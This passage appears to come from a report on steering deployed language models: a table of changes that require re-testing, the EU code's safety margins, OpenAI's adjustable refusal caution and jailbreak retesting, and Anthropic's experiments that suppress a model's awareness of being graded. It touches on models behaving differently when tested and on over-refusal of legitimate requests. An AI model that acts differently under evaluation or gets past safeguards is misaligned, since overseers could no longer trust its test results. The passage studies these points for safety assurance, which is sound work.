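| Allowance | Size, reason and the conditions it covers |
| Conditions tested | English and Spanish; conversations of up to 16,000 tokens |
| Misuse tests | Attacks tried, date, and success rates with and without steering |
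| Fallback | The unsteered model with the same system prompt |

The fallback also needs testing in advance. In this example, it turns off the vector but keeps the system prompt, which still steers the model and lowers its task performance.

Some changes should trigger new measurements before the deployer releases them.

| Change | Why the old margin may not hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vector and its strength may no longer suit the hidden states | Rebuild the vector and repeat the whole selection |
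| Compression | Bhandari and Wade's combined results were reassuring for 8-bit models but inconclusive for 4-bit ones | Test the compressed model with and without steering |
| New language | Losses grew in Yang and colleagues' tests even when the effect held | Run the protected tasks in that language |
| New system prompt, tool or template | The surrounding text can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect | Test the complete setting again |
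| New decoding rule or software | It may amplify the vector or change where it acts | Check that the vector is active, then test again |
| Much longer conversations | Steering can interfere more with finding facts in long texts | Test at the new length |
| Newly discovered attack | The misuse margin may be smaller than earlier searches suggested | Try the attack with and without steering |

A deployer who rents a model through an online service may not know when the provider changes it. Running the same small set of questions every week would reveal large changes, though 200 questions would usually miss a loss of two or three points.

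### Current practice

The closest official counterpart to such a margin is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to set trigger points for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, based on factors such as elapsed time, training compute, user access or the computing power available when the model runs. They also carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market.

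That assessment has the same parts as a steering margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies choose how much risk they will accept but must define it in advance, so they can't relax it when a release is due. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they must also quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in their evaluations and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. However, the code covers large-scale risks to society and sets no limit on how much accuracy a customer-service assistant may lose when its deployer steers it. The code's margin is closer to the one against misuse.

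Companies already adjust deployed models in ways that would benefit from both margins. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes training the model so that its refusal boundary can become more cautious for users flagged as potentially high-risk. This adjustable caution works like a steering strength, although it comes from training. The natural measurement is how many legitimate requests the model refuses at each level of caution. OpenAI also retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which checks whether old attacks have started working again. Neither practice is a steering margin, which would state an acceptable loss and how far the chosen setting is from causing it. Companies may measure such margins internally without publishing them.

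Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists experiments that steer Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded and suppress its internal signs of being tested. The experiments are used to study the model and check how far its evaluations can be trusted. The card also documents a change to a product safeguard that limits help with building frontier AI models. The first version of the safeguard was meant to use steering in a narrow set of cases without telling the user. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic replaced that version with one that sends the request to an Opus model, and in Anthropic's own apps the user sees which model answered. The card's changelog lists the sections that changed and notes that the discussion of the model's welfare still refers to the earlier version. A steering record needs the same kind of entry when a setting changes,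 so that readers don't take test results from the old setting as evidence about the new one.
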